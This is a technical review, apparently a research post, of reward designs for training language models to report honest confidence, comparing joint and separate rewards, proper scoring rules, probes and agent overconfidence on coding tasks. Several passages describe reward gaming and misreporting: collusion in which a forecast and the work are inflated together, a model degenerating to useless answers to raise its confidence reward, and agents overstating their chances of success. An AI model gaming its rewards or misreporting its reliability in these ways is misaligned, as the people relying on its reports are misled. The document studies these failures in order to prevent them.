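A natural pair of scores fails because the worker may hide that the task is easy. Let x̂ be the forecast time and x′ the actual time. The worker receives 2x̂ − x′, which falls with every extra day of work, so the worker has a reason to hurry. The manager receives a constant minus (x̂ − x′)², a proper scoring rule for the expected time, so the manager has a reason to be accurate. But the worker's score also rises with x̂, so the worker gains if the manager doesn't know the task is easy and forecasts a longer time.

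The pair can do even better by colluding. Suppose both know that the task takes 10 days. If they are honest, the worker scores 10 and the manager loses nothing. If they agree that the manager will forecast 20 days and the worker will take 20, the worker scores 20. The manager still loses nothing because the forecast is accurate, but the company loses 10 days.

Their main theorem describes every pair of differentiable scores that achieves all four aims. Each person's score must have the form

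S(x′, x̂) = f(x′) + G(x̂) + G′(x̂)(x′ − x̂)

where G is convex. This is the tangent-line formula for proper scoring rules, with an added payment f that depends only on the completion time. The added payment must be steep enough that delay never raises the worker's score, or the combined score, at any forecast.

For a task with a 30-day limit, one solution is to give each person a score of (30 − x′)² − (x̂ − x′)². The first term rewards finishing early, and the second penalizes an inaccurate forecast. Honest work on the 10-day task now earns each person 400 points, compared with 100 if they agree to take 20 days. The worker also has a reason to share information, because a more accurate forecast raises their own score.

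In the AI case, the policy is the worker and the reporter is the manager. A policy rewarded only for success meets the conditions on the worker only weakly, because its reward is the same whether it reveals information to the reporter or hides it. Bacon and colleagues also assume that effort does not reduce the worker's payoff, which would not hold for a policy whose reward includes a penalty for long reasoning.

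If a single model maximizes both rewards, the condition on the combined score is the important one. The sum is a joint reward again, so k must not exceed 1, or failure with a report of 0 would receive a higher total reward than success with the same report. The limit is unnecessary when the rewards go to truly separate recipients, but keeping it adds a second safeguard, because a model that finds a way to pursue the total still has no reason to fail on purpose. Full forecasts of a program's test scores have no such safeguard, since the sum distorts the choice of program at every weight.

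### What separation means inside one network

Most methods with separate rewards still use one network to produce both the answer and the report, and separate only the credit given to each part of the text. Under a joint reward, training can make a wrong answer more likely because the low confidence reported with it was accurate.

DCPO, the method of Ma and colleagues, prevents this by masking the learning signals, so that the answer reward trains only the answer and the confidence reward trains only the confidence report. The policy therefore gets no credit for giving answers that are easy to judge. Similarly, the recommender in Oesterheld's scheme is not rewarded for the forecaster's score.

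However, the two signals still "share parameters but no credit", as Fan and colleagues say of their own version. An update that lowers the model's stated confidence on geometry problems also changes weights it uses to solve them. The masked signals give the model no incentive to choose answers that fail predictably, but nothing ensures that this interference with its answers is harmless.

The method of Fan and colleagues also reconnects the two parts by giving more weight to answers whose outcome was far from the report, such as a confident mistake or an unexpected success. The report then affects how strongly the policy learns from each answer, but not whether success counts as good. They found that this weighting improved accuracy on both mathematics and code, so a link between the two parts isn't always a defect.

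### The gradient conflict

Ma and colleagues motivate masking with a proposition about gradients, the directions in which training moves a network's weights. They consider a single question and give every possible output a fixed confidence. The model's confidence on the question is the average confidence of the outputs it might write. They assume that this average exceeds the model's accuracy and that right outputs tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. They prove that, under these conditions, the direction that raises accuracy opposes the direction that reduces calibration error.

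For example, a model might have two possible outputs, a right one with a confidence of 0.9 and a wrong one with a confidence of 0.7. If it writes each half the time, its accuracy is 0.5 and its average confidence is 0.8. If it writes the right output more often, its accuracy rises, but so does its average confidence, which was already too high. Writing the wrong output more often lowers both.

But the proof treats the accuracy inside the calibration error as a fixed target, when it moves too. If the model writes the right output 60 per cent of the time, its average confidence rises only to 0.82, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.30 to 0.22. If it writes the wrong output 60 per cent of the time, the gap grows to 0.38. Let p be the accuracy, c the average confidence, and d the difference between the average confidence of right and wrong outputs. For a squared calibration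 error, the proposition gives the alignment of the two directions as

−2(c − p) · p(1 − p) · d

which is negative when the model is overconfident. Including the movement of the target changes it to

2(c − p) · p(1 − p) · (1 − d)

and this is never negative for an overconfident model, because d can't exceed 1.

So the conflict arises in training procedures that treat the measured success rate as given, not in joint rewards generally. RLCR, the joint reward of Damani and colleagues, includes the answer's effect on the calibration penalty. That penalty is much larger for a confident wrong answer than for a confident right one, so it strengthens an overconfident model's incentive to answer correctly.

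### What masking achieved in practice

The experiments support DCPO better than the proposition does. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem, and separately trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems. The table averages their results over five mathematics tests and three code tests. The joint reward is RLCR.

| Tests and model | Accuracy, correctness only (%) | Accuracy, joint reward (%) | Accuracy, DCPO (%) | ECE, joint reward | ECE, DCPO |
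|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 60.4 | 56.5 | 60.8 | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-14B | 64.3 | 59.8 | 64.5 | 0.140 | 0.135 |
| Code, Qwen3-8B | 51.4 | 48.2 | 51.5 | 0.186 | 0.175 |

Both methods left the 8B model's stated confidence much better calibrated than correctness-only training did, which gave an ECE of 0.372 in mathematics. Their calibration was similar, but DCPO kept the accuracy of correctness-only training, while the joint reward lost three to five percentage points.

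Ma and colleagues also removed DCPO's components one at a time. Removing the separation of the two signals lowered accuracy in mathematics from 60.8 to 57.3 per cent and raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.258. This is the most direct evidence for masking, but sharing credit can't be the only reason for the poor calibration, because RLCR shares credit too and its ECE in the same comparison was 0.139. RLCR and DCPO also score confidence differently, and DCPO's score has a flaw.

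### DCPO's confidence reward is not proper

DCPO bases the report's reward on its absolute rather than squared distance from the mixed target. In the main experiments, that target is the average of the group's success rate and the verdict on this attempt. Suppose the group is large, its success rate is 0.7, and the reporter has no other information about this attempt. After a success, which happens 70 per cent of the time, the target is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85. After a failure, it is 0.35.

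When the penalty is the plain distance between the report and the target, the report with the lowest expected penalty is the target's median. Here the median is 0.85, although the answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. Reporting 0.85 has an expected penalty of 0.15, while the honest report of 0.70 has an expected penalty of 0.21. With a squared penalty, the best report would be the target's mean, which is 0.7.

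The distortion pushes every report halfway towards the nearer end of the scale. At p = 0.9 the best report is 0.95, and at p = 0.3 it is 0.15. As p passes 0.5, the best report jumps from about 0.25 to about 0.75. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* also points out that this reward isn't proper. Ma and colleagues prove that separately trained confidence is accurate at its optimum, but their theorem assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, and their own reward isn't one. They combined plain distance with the group's success rate because this gives a less noisy training signal.

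The table's averages don't show the flaw, since DCPO is slightly better calibrated than RLCR, which uses a proper rule. Varying the weights in the target also gave results the theory wouldn't predict. With the group's success rate as the only target, the median is close to the true rate and the best report is nearly honest. Yet this version had the worst average ECE, 0.209. It was the best calibrated on MATH-500, an easier test, with an ECE of 0.038, but its ECE on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 0.433. What the model learned about questions it often solved apparently didn't carry over to much harder ones.

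The incentive is still wrong, and a better optimizer would follow it more closely. Fan and colleagues fix this by keeping the mixed target but using the squared distance. They prove that the best reports for each question then average to the model's success rate on it, although these reports understate the differences between its good and bad answers.

*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a squared penalty with separate credit. Its method, CoCA, makes the model state its confidence before it answers, and compares that number with the success rate of the whole group. The best report is the model's chance of solving the question. Because the answer comes after the confidence report, masking also prevents the model from earning reward by answering incorrectly to match a low forecast.

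### Do joint rewards really cost accuracy?

Results from other experiments differ on how much a joint reward lowers accuracy, and even on whether DCPO avoids the loss. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, trained a small separate network to judge the policy's answers and left the policy's training unchanged. They compared this approach with RLCR and DCPO, using the same base model, training problems and about the same number of steps as Ma and colleagues. RLCR ended 9.9 points less accurate than the policy with a separate reporter, and DCPO ended 5.0 points less accurate. Under both methods, accuracy declined as calibration improved.

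Damani and colleagues found almost no loss in performance from their joint reward on HotpotQA, and Li and colleagues found no loss from joint credit when they compared it with separate credit in CoCA. The table lists the differences.

| Source and test | Joint reward compared with | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues, five mathematics tests | Policy with a separate reporter | −9.9 |
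| Ma and colleagues, five mathematics tests, 8B model | Correctness-only training | −3.9 |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Correctness-only training | −0.9 |
| Li and colleagues, four mathematics tests | Separate credit | +2.9 |
| Li and colleagues, two code tests | Separate credit | −0.1 |

Some of this variation is noise. The AIME has only 30 questions a year, but these averages give it as much weight as tests with hundreds. In Li and colleagues' mathematics result, the model trained with the joint reward solved four of the 2025 AIME questions and the model trained with separate credit solved one. Those three questions account for 2.5 points of the 2.9-point difference in the averages. In Ma and colleagues' comparison of two models that both stated a confidence, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 40.0 to 32.8 per cent, a difference of about nine correct answers in 120 attempts.

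Asking a model to state its confidence can also lower accuracy by itself. When Ma and colleagues asked this of their correctness-only 8B model, its average accuracy in mathematics fell from 60.4 to 57.4 per cent, only 0.9 points above the model trained with the joint reward. Ni and colleagues saw a similar fall on the 2024 AIME, from 47.3 to 43.0 per cent. Comparing a model that states a confidence with one that doesn't may therefore lead us to attribute an effect of the prompt to the reward. Still, the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because DCPO's models also state a confidence and Ma and colleagues found no loss of accuracy for them.

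Damani and colleagues prove that their reward is highest for the best available answer with an honest report. This is consistent with a real loss during training, because the proof describes the optimum. Training has a limited number of steps to reach it, and a joint reward can weaken the learning signal. Under RLCR, the reward at a report of q is 2q higher for success than for failure. At a report of 0.1 the difference is only 0.2, compared with 1 under correctness-only training. The policy therefore learns less from a rare success on hard questions, where honest reports are low.

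Results in *On the effectiveness of reward functions* fit this explanation. The paper trained Qwen2.5-3B with several joint rewards, all of which make honesty and best effort optimal in theory. The training didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so a smaller difference in reward between success and failure meant a weaker signal. The table gives that difference when the reported confidence is 0.1, and the model's accuracy on the easier questions in DeepMath-103K, a collection of mathematics problems. The differences are calculated from each reward's formula. The overconfidence and underconfidence rewards are named for the direction in which they tend to bias reports.

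| Reward | Extra reward for success at a report of 0.1 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.00 | 53.1 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.33 | 53.2 |
| Brier penalty with weight 1 (RLCR) | 0.20 | 51.1 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.14 | 49.5 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.11 | 33.1 |

Accuracy falls as the extra reward for success shrinks, and it drops 20 points with the hybrid reward, even though that reward has no dishonest optimum. On BigMath, another collection of mathematics problems, the model was already much more accurate and all these rewards gave similar results. So the explanation is plausible but rests mainly on one data set. If it is right, the practical benefit of separate rewards is that success always adds 1 to the policy's reward, however low the reported confidence.

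Calibration also depends on the method. Li and colleagues compared models trained only on mathematics. The joint reward had the lower ECE on mathematics tests, at 0.09 against 0.12, but separate credit had the lower ECE on code, at 0.15 against 0.23. On code, separate credit also had an AUROC of 0.74, while the joint reward's was 0.52, close to chance. What the model learned about its confidence from separate credit seems to have carried over better to code.

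Separating the rewards in time is much riskier than separating them within each output. Li and colleagues trained a model for correctness first and then for confidence alone. In the second stage, its responses became very short. When asked to calculate a trigonometric expression, it said that the instruction was unclear and reported a confidence of 0.005. The confidence reward rose while the answers became useless. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains one report before the reasoning and another after it, keeps a correctness reward throughout to prevent this. The correctness reward is unnecessary only once the policy's weights stop changing.

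### Does learning to predict itself change a network?

Even with no shared credit, a network that learns to forecast its own behaviour might become easier to forecast. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small networks that classified handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews. Each network also had to predict the activations of some of its own internal units. The training loss was the classification error plus a weighted squared difference between the predicted and actual activations. Training could reduce that difference by improving the prediction or by changing the activations.

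Self-prediction made the networks simpler, as measured by the spread of the final layer's weights and an estimate of the effective number of parameters. In the digit task, giving more weight to self-prediction generally simplified them further. Accuracy barely changed in most cases, but the smallest networks failed at the digit task itself when the weight on self-prediction was highest.

This experiment shows what can happen when training can change the quantity being predicted. Masking is designed to restrict such changes. In the networks of Premakumar and colleagues, the training signal flowed through the activations as well as the prediction. In DCPO, the confidence reward doesn't flow back through the choice of answer, so it can affect that choice only through side effects on the shared weights.

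Language models show such side effects. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), fine-tuning models to predict features of their own behaviour improved the predictions but also changed the behaviour. On one test, the models became more typical of language models, so averaging other models' behaviour also predicted theirs better than before. Part of the apparent gain in self-knowledge came from this change. *Strangers to Themselves* therefore recommends measuring a model's behaviour again after fine-tuning and comparing its predictions with the new measurements.

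The effect doesn't explain every success at self-prediction. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own responses and tested whether the training had merely made those responses more predictable. It resampled the prompts so that the trained and untrained models' behaviour was about equally varied, and its results held.

None of these experiments trained a model to forecast whether its answers would be right. To test this, a designer could train two copies of a policy, one with a separately rewarded report and one without, and have each attempt the same questions many times. If learning to report makes the policy more predictable, the reporting copy's success rates on individual questions should be closer to 0 or 1 than the other copy's, even if both have the same overall accuracy.

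## Does a separate reporter know what the policy knows?

Separate rewards can make a reporter honest, but the reporter may have very little information to base its reports on. A classifier that reads only the policy's written answer might miss information in the policy's internal state, such as whether the policy recalled a fact or made it up. Its honest report would then be less useful than one from the policy itself.

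### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose that, given what the reporter knows, an answer has probability p of being right. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, gives a formula for the expected Brier reward. Written as a penalty for a report of q, it is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The reporter can remove the second term by being honest. It can reduce the first only by learning more about the answer.

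Averaging over many answers splits the Brier score into calibration and discrimination. Let μ be the share of all answers that are right, and let r be the share that are right among answers with the same report q. Then

average Brier score = μ(1 − μ) + average of (q − r)² − variance of r

The first term depends only on the policy. The second term is calibration error, which is zero for an honest reporter in the long run. The variance of r measures discrimination, which is how much success rates differ between answers that receive different reports.

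For example, suppose a policy gets 90 per cent of questions right on familiar topics and 30 per cent on obscure ones, and half the questions are of each kind. An honest reporter that can't recognize the topics gives 0.6 every time, while one that can gives 0.9 for familiar topics and 0.3 for obscure ones. The table also includes a reporter that recognizes the topics but exaggerates.

| Reporter | Reports | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
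|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, can't recognize topics | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Honest, recognizes topics | 0.9 or 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Exaggerates, recognizes topics | 1.0 or 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The exaggerating reporter scores much better than the honest one that can't recognize topics. A designer with a record of past outcomes could also correct the exaggerated reports by replacing 1.0 with 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.3, but no such correction would make the honest reporter's constant 0.6 informative.

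### One jointly trained model against separate reporters

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR, their joint reward, with several separate reporters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which normally come with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the necessary facts. They kept both of these paragraphs for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest. Every question came with eight paragraphs in total, so the model had to detect missing facts from the text. It made 32 attempts at each question, and in each it wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence.

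The researchers tested the separate reporters on a policy trained only for correctness. The reporters were a linear probe and two classifiers that read the policy's written solutions, one trained with the logarithmic score and the other with the Brier score. The researchers also tested the average probability the policy assigned to the words of its answer.

The tests used 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both necessary paragraphs present, and six data sets the models hadn't trained on. On HotpotQA, RLCR got 62.1 per cent right and the policy trained for correctness got 63.0 per cent. On the other six sets, RLCR averaged 56.2 per cent and the policy trained for correctness averaged 53.9 per cent.

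| Reporter | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar sets | AUROC, unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Classifier, logarithmic score | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Classifier, Brier score | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

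On HotpotQA, the AUROCs of RLCR and the classifiers have margins of error of about 0.04, so 0.69 and 0.66 are hard to tell apart. The probability of the answer's words had the highest AUROC and by far the worst ECE. It was informative but much too high, because the policy had usually reached an answer during its reasoning and was then nearly certain to write it.

RLCR's advantage on unfamiliar tasks is more uneven than the averages suggest. The next table compares RLCR with the classifier trained on the logarithmic score.

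| Unfamiliar data set | ECE, RLCR | ECE, classifier | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| MATH-500 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

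RLCR's lower average ECE comes entirely from SimpleQA. Without that set, its average is 0.18 and the classifier's is 0.16. RLCR's AUROC is higher on all six sets, although only slightly on GPQA and MATH-500. On unfamiliar tasks, joint training therefore mainly improved discrimination. Part of the difference may arise because each reporter judged a different policy's answers.

In mathematics, the classifier did better than RLCR on familiar problems. After training on 15,000 problems with numerical answers, it had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR, and both had an ECE of 0.10. RLCR's analyses of its uncertainty were generic and seldom mentioned particular steps. Damani and colleagues then trained another version that first learned from 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. This version matched the classifier's AUROC of 0.78, but its accuracy on unfamiliar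 tasks was 43.8 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent for plain RLCR. It often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a prompt line that warned against this raised its accuracy to 49.8 per cent.

### Why might joint training carry over better?

Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for RLCR's better results on unfamiliar tasks. The model reasons about its uncertainty in words, its confidence must keep adapting as its answers improve during training, and it can use the same internal representations to answer and to judge its answer. Their other experiments test these ideas only partly.

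Written reasoning about uncertainty improves calibration, but it seems to make much difference only when the model has been trained with a reward for accurate confidence. Telling the trained RLCR model to skip its analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the unfamiliar datasets, where the classifier's ECE was 0.24. Asking the correctness-only policy for the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the unfamiliar datasets.

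The researchers also trained classifiers on RLCR's outputs, with the confidence numbers removed, and compared them with classifiers trained on the correctness-only policy's outputs. RLCR's written analyses helped classifiers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters but not one with 7 billion. A large enough classifier could apparently find the same signs of error in the solution itself.

The evidence for shared representations is weaker. The linear probe used the policy's internal state and had an AUROC of only 0.55 on HotpotQA, while the classifiers used only text and reached about 0.66. The probe's low score doesn't rule out the explanation, because a linear function of one layer may be too simple to extract what the policy represents.

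Another experiment started with the finished correctness-only policy and rewarded only its analysis and confidence. This model could reason about its uncertainty and use the policy's representations, but its confidence no longer had to adapt as the answers improved. Its accuracy stayed at 62.0 per cent. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08, so its confidence roughly matched how often the policy was right, but its AUROC was only 0.53, which means its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

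That result fits the idea that adapting to a changing policy helps. It could also have arisen because the correctness-only policy almost always reported a confidence near 1, which training is slow to change. Damani and colleagues suspect that such a policy is a poor starting point.

### Training only the report with a logarithmic score

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) got much better results from training only the report in *Rewarding Doubt*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which hadn't gone through this kind of correctness-only training, and used TriviaQA questions. The model first wrote an answer. With the question and answer held fixed, it then gave a confidence from 0 to 10. The reward was ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1. They kept q slightly away from 0 and 1 because ln 0 is infinite.

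ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1 per cent. Training changed weights that the model uses to answer, but the side effects were small. In four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy rose or fell by less than two percentage points.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a probe on the model's internal states. On TriviaQA, the probe's ECE of 0.019 was slightly better than that of the stated confidence, and its AUROC of 0.82 was slightly worse. The probe also had the lower ECE in all four other models, sometimes by a wide margin, as with Qwen2.5-3B (0.019 against 0.148).

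The stated confidence carried over to new tasks better than the probe did. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, its ECE was 0.11 and its AUROC 0.66, compared with 0.21 and 0.55 for the probe. On CommonsenseQA, training barely changed the stated confidence's ECE, from 0.28 to 0.29, but raised its AUROC from 0.54 to 0.64.

In both sets of experiments, a simple probe worked well or tolerably on familiar questions and poorly on unfamiliar ones. A language model trained to state its confidence did better on the unfamiliar questions, whether or not its answers were trained at the same time.

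### Does a model know more about itself than another model does?

These comparisons don't show that a model has private knowledge of its own mistakes. A better test is to take one model's record of successes and failures, train both that model and a different one on it, and see which predicts new outcomes better.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) compared how well Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's correctness on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The reporters saw each question but not the answer. Llama's predictions were 77.6 per cent accurate and Qwen's were 78.2 per cent accurate. Alone, these figures are weak evidence, because Llama gets about 78.3 per cent of MMLU right and a reporter that always predicted success would have done equally well.

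When the reporters were also given the answers, Qwen judged both models better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, which was more useful than having produced the answer under review.

Training a reporter on the records of several models also helped. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the successes and failures of eight models and compared it with eight reporters, each trained on one model's record. The general reporter was 2.2 percentage points more accurate on average, and its AUROC was 0.04 higher. For answers by Gemma3-27B, AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.87, and ECE was 0.03 without recalibration. Much of the information a reporter needs seems to be common to many models, such as which questions are hard and what a doubtful answer looks like.

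This common knowledge could also hide private knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used that model's own internal states as it read the question, and others used another model's states for the same question. The main experiments covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Across the full set of test questions, probes that used the model's own states generally did no better than probes that used another model's.

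However, any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the mathematics problems. A probe could therefore predict one model's success fairly well from signs that another model knew the answer. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states now gave better predictions for all three models and all three data sets. The AUROC advantage was between 0.015 and 0.034 when the competing probes included one on the larger Qwen-3-32B. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, as one would expect if it came from the model's attempt to recall the fact. There was no advantage on the mathematics problems, even those that only one of the two models got right.

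Choosing such questions puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If it has learned that Qwen is more likely to be right when Llama is, it will be wrong exactly where the two models differ. The result on factual questions therefore shows that a model's own states contain some extra information, but overstates how much a user would gain from it. The result on mathematics is more convincing, because a model's own states gave no advantage even though the choice of questions favored them.

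A separate reporter thus loses little in mathematics without access to the policy's internal state, and a little more on questions of fact. These experiments used models far smaller than the best current ones, and most of the probes read the states before the model had reasoned about the question, so they can't show what information about itself a large model might gain while working through a long problem.

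### Can agents predict success on long tasks?

An agent that works for many steps has more to report on than a model answering one question. It can estimate its chances of success before starting, revise that estimate as it works, and judge the finished result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested all three with the then-frontier models GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems that usually require changes to several files. A second copy of the same model, which could read files but couldn't run code or tests, made the estimates.

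| Model | Actual success (%) | Mean forecast before, halfway, after (%) | AUROC before, halfway, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70, 63, 73 | 0.62, 0.51, 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99, 80, 77 | 0.53, 0.64, 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64, 37, 61 | 0.64, 0.52, 0.55 |

All three models were badly overconfident, and seeing the finished work didn't help them tell success from failure. Each model's AUROC was slightly higher before the attempt than after it, though with only 100 tasks these differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code reassures a reviewer, while a reviewer who sees only the task description has to think about what could go wrong.

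Claude's doubts during the work were no more informative. Its average forecast fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through a task to 17 per cent at the three-quarter point, but it fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its forecasts and improved calibration for all three models. For GPT, the ECE of the final review fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but the forecasts fell equally for good and bad code, and AUROC didn't improve. Recalibrating GPT's original forecasts, by fitting a curve that converts them into observed success rates, brought ECE down to 0.01 but would leave AUROC at 0.58. Most of the corrected reports would be close to GPT's overall success rate of 35 per cent, so a user would learn little from them about any particular task. For Claude and Gemini, looking for bugs lowered the forecasts more on failed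 tasks than on successful ones and raised AUROC to 0.64 and 0.57, although neither change was clearly larger than chance.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, questioned the agent itself instead of a second copy. After every action on 499 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, they asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate their chance of success. All ten were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked. Four of the ten were significantly better at telling successes from failures after finishing than after their first action.

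Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, while the second copy of Claude Opus became less confident as it watched. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, so their AUROC improved at first. Their confidence then rose slowly on tasks they were failing, and AUROC fell below its starting level. The two results may differ because an agent judges its own approach more favourably than a copy asked to look for signs of confusion would, but the tasks and models also differed.

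Some models became less overconfident after failing. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and showed it the result of every contract it accepted. All the models continued to predict success more than half the time, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. The models' choices were broadly consistent with their stated probabilities and some aversion to risk, which suggests that these probabilities reflect something the models act on.

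Agents that search for information judge their work much better once it is finished than while it is in progress. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, the largest being the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. The models used web search to answer hard research and exam questions, with up to 80 searches or page visits per attempt, and stated their confidence at every step. Their final confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with at most 0.60 halfway through and less than 0.70 after 90 per cent of the steps.

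The main reason seems to be that agents change direction. In BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, agents abandoned at least one line of search in 87 per cent of attempts, and 8.5 on average. Confidence in a line of search that the agent later drops is a poor guide to whether the final answer is right. Consistent with this, the correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 before the last change of direction and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it.

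The contrast with software may come from how much evidence of success an agent has when it finishes. A researcher who finds a person matching every clue has good evidence, but a programmer who can't run the tests may struggle to tell a correct change from one that misses a case.

All of these agents reported their confidence without being trained to. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to forecast the final outcome at every step of simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. The agent made six attempts at each task, and the reward combined success with a score for its confidence. ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent's success rate did not drop. AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward, compared with 0.02 for an agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format.

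One of the rewards wasn't strictly proper because it added a bonus of 0.4q(1 − q) to the Brier reward, where q is the report, to keep reports away from 0 and 1. An agent with chance p of success does best under this reward by reporting (p + 0.2)/1.4, which is about 0.79 when p is 0.9. The bonus limits how well calibrated the agent can become, but the best reports still rank cases by their chance of success.

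When an agent reports its confidence at every step, the reports can get a high AUROC merely by falling over time, because long attempts are more likely to be failing. In a separate experiment, Hathidara trained agents on recorded attempts in three environments and found AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.85. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did as well or better in two of the three. After Hathidara removed the effect of step number and output length, the trained agents' reports still had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained agent's were close to chance.

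In the live ALFWorld experiment, the trained agent could identify from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. A confidence report like this could help a user decide which tasks to give the agent, but it would give little warning that a particular attempt was going wrong.

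## What if the report changes the outcome it predicts?

A forecast made before or during a task can affect the outcome. Researchers call a forecast *performative* if it influences the event it predicts. For example, if an agent puts its chance of success at 0.2, a colleague may help, and the task may then succeed. The argument for separate rewards relied on reports having no such effect.

### How a report can affect the outcome

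A confidence report can change the outcome most directly by influencing the policy's answer. In CoCA, the confidence-first method of Li and colleagues, the model states its confidence before it writes its answer. A high number might lead it to answer quickly, and a low one to check its work. Zhou (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added 50 expressions of certainty, doubt or sourcing to question-answering prompts and found that language models' accuracy varied by more than 80 per cent depending on the expression. Accuracy was 7 per cent lower with expressions of high certainty than with expressions of low certainty. Those models are old, and the expressions came from the prompt, so the effect of a current model's own number could be quite different.

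A report can also determine how much computation a task gets. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a system that gives more attempts to questions that look hard but solvable than to those that look easy or unsolvable. If each attempt at a question has a 30 per cent chance of success, and a checker can recognize a right answer, eight attempts have a 94 per cent chance of producing at least one. If the report wrongly rates that question unsolvable, the system gives it fewer attempts, which makes failure much more likely.

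The report can't change the outcome in these ways if it comes after the answer is final, as in RLCR and DCPO, and the grader doesn't see it. Late reports also tend to be better informed. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence stated before and after answering, using 1,800 samples in each subject area. Confidence stated afterward was usually better calibrated and more predictive of success. Most gains were modest, and the largest were in mathematics.

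However, waiting can take many more tokens. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, CoCA needed about 10 tokens to produce its confidence on mathematics problems, and RLCR needed about 840. RLCR's AUROC on those problems was higher, at 0.85 against 0.73, but CoCA's was slightly higher on code and factual questions. An early number is useful because someone can still act on it, for example by sending the question to a stronger model, but acting on it also makes it performative.

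### A worked example

Let p(q) be the success probability after a report of q. Suppose that

p(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

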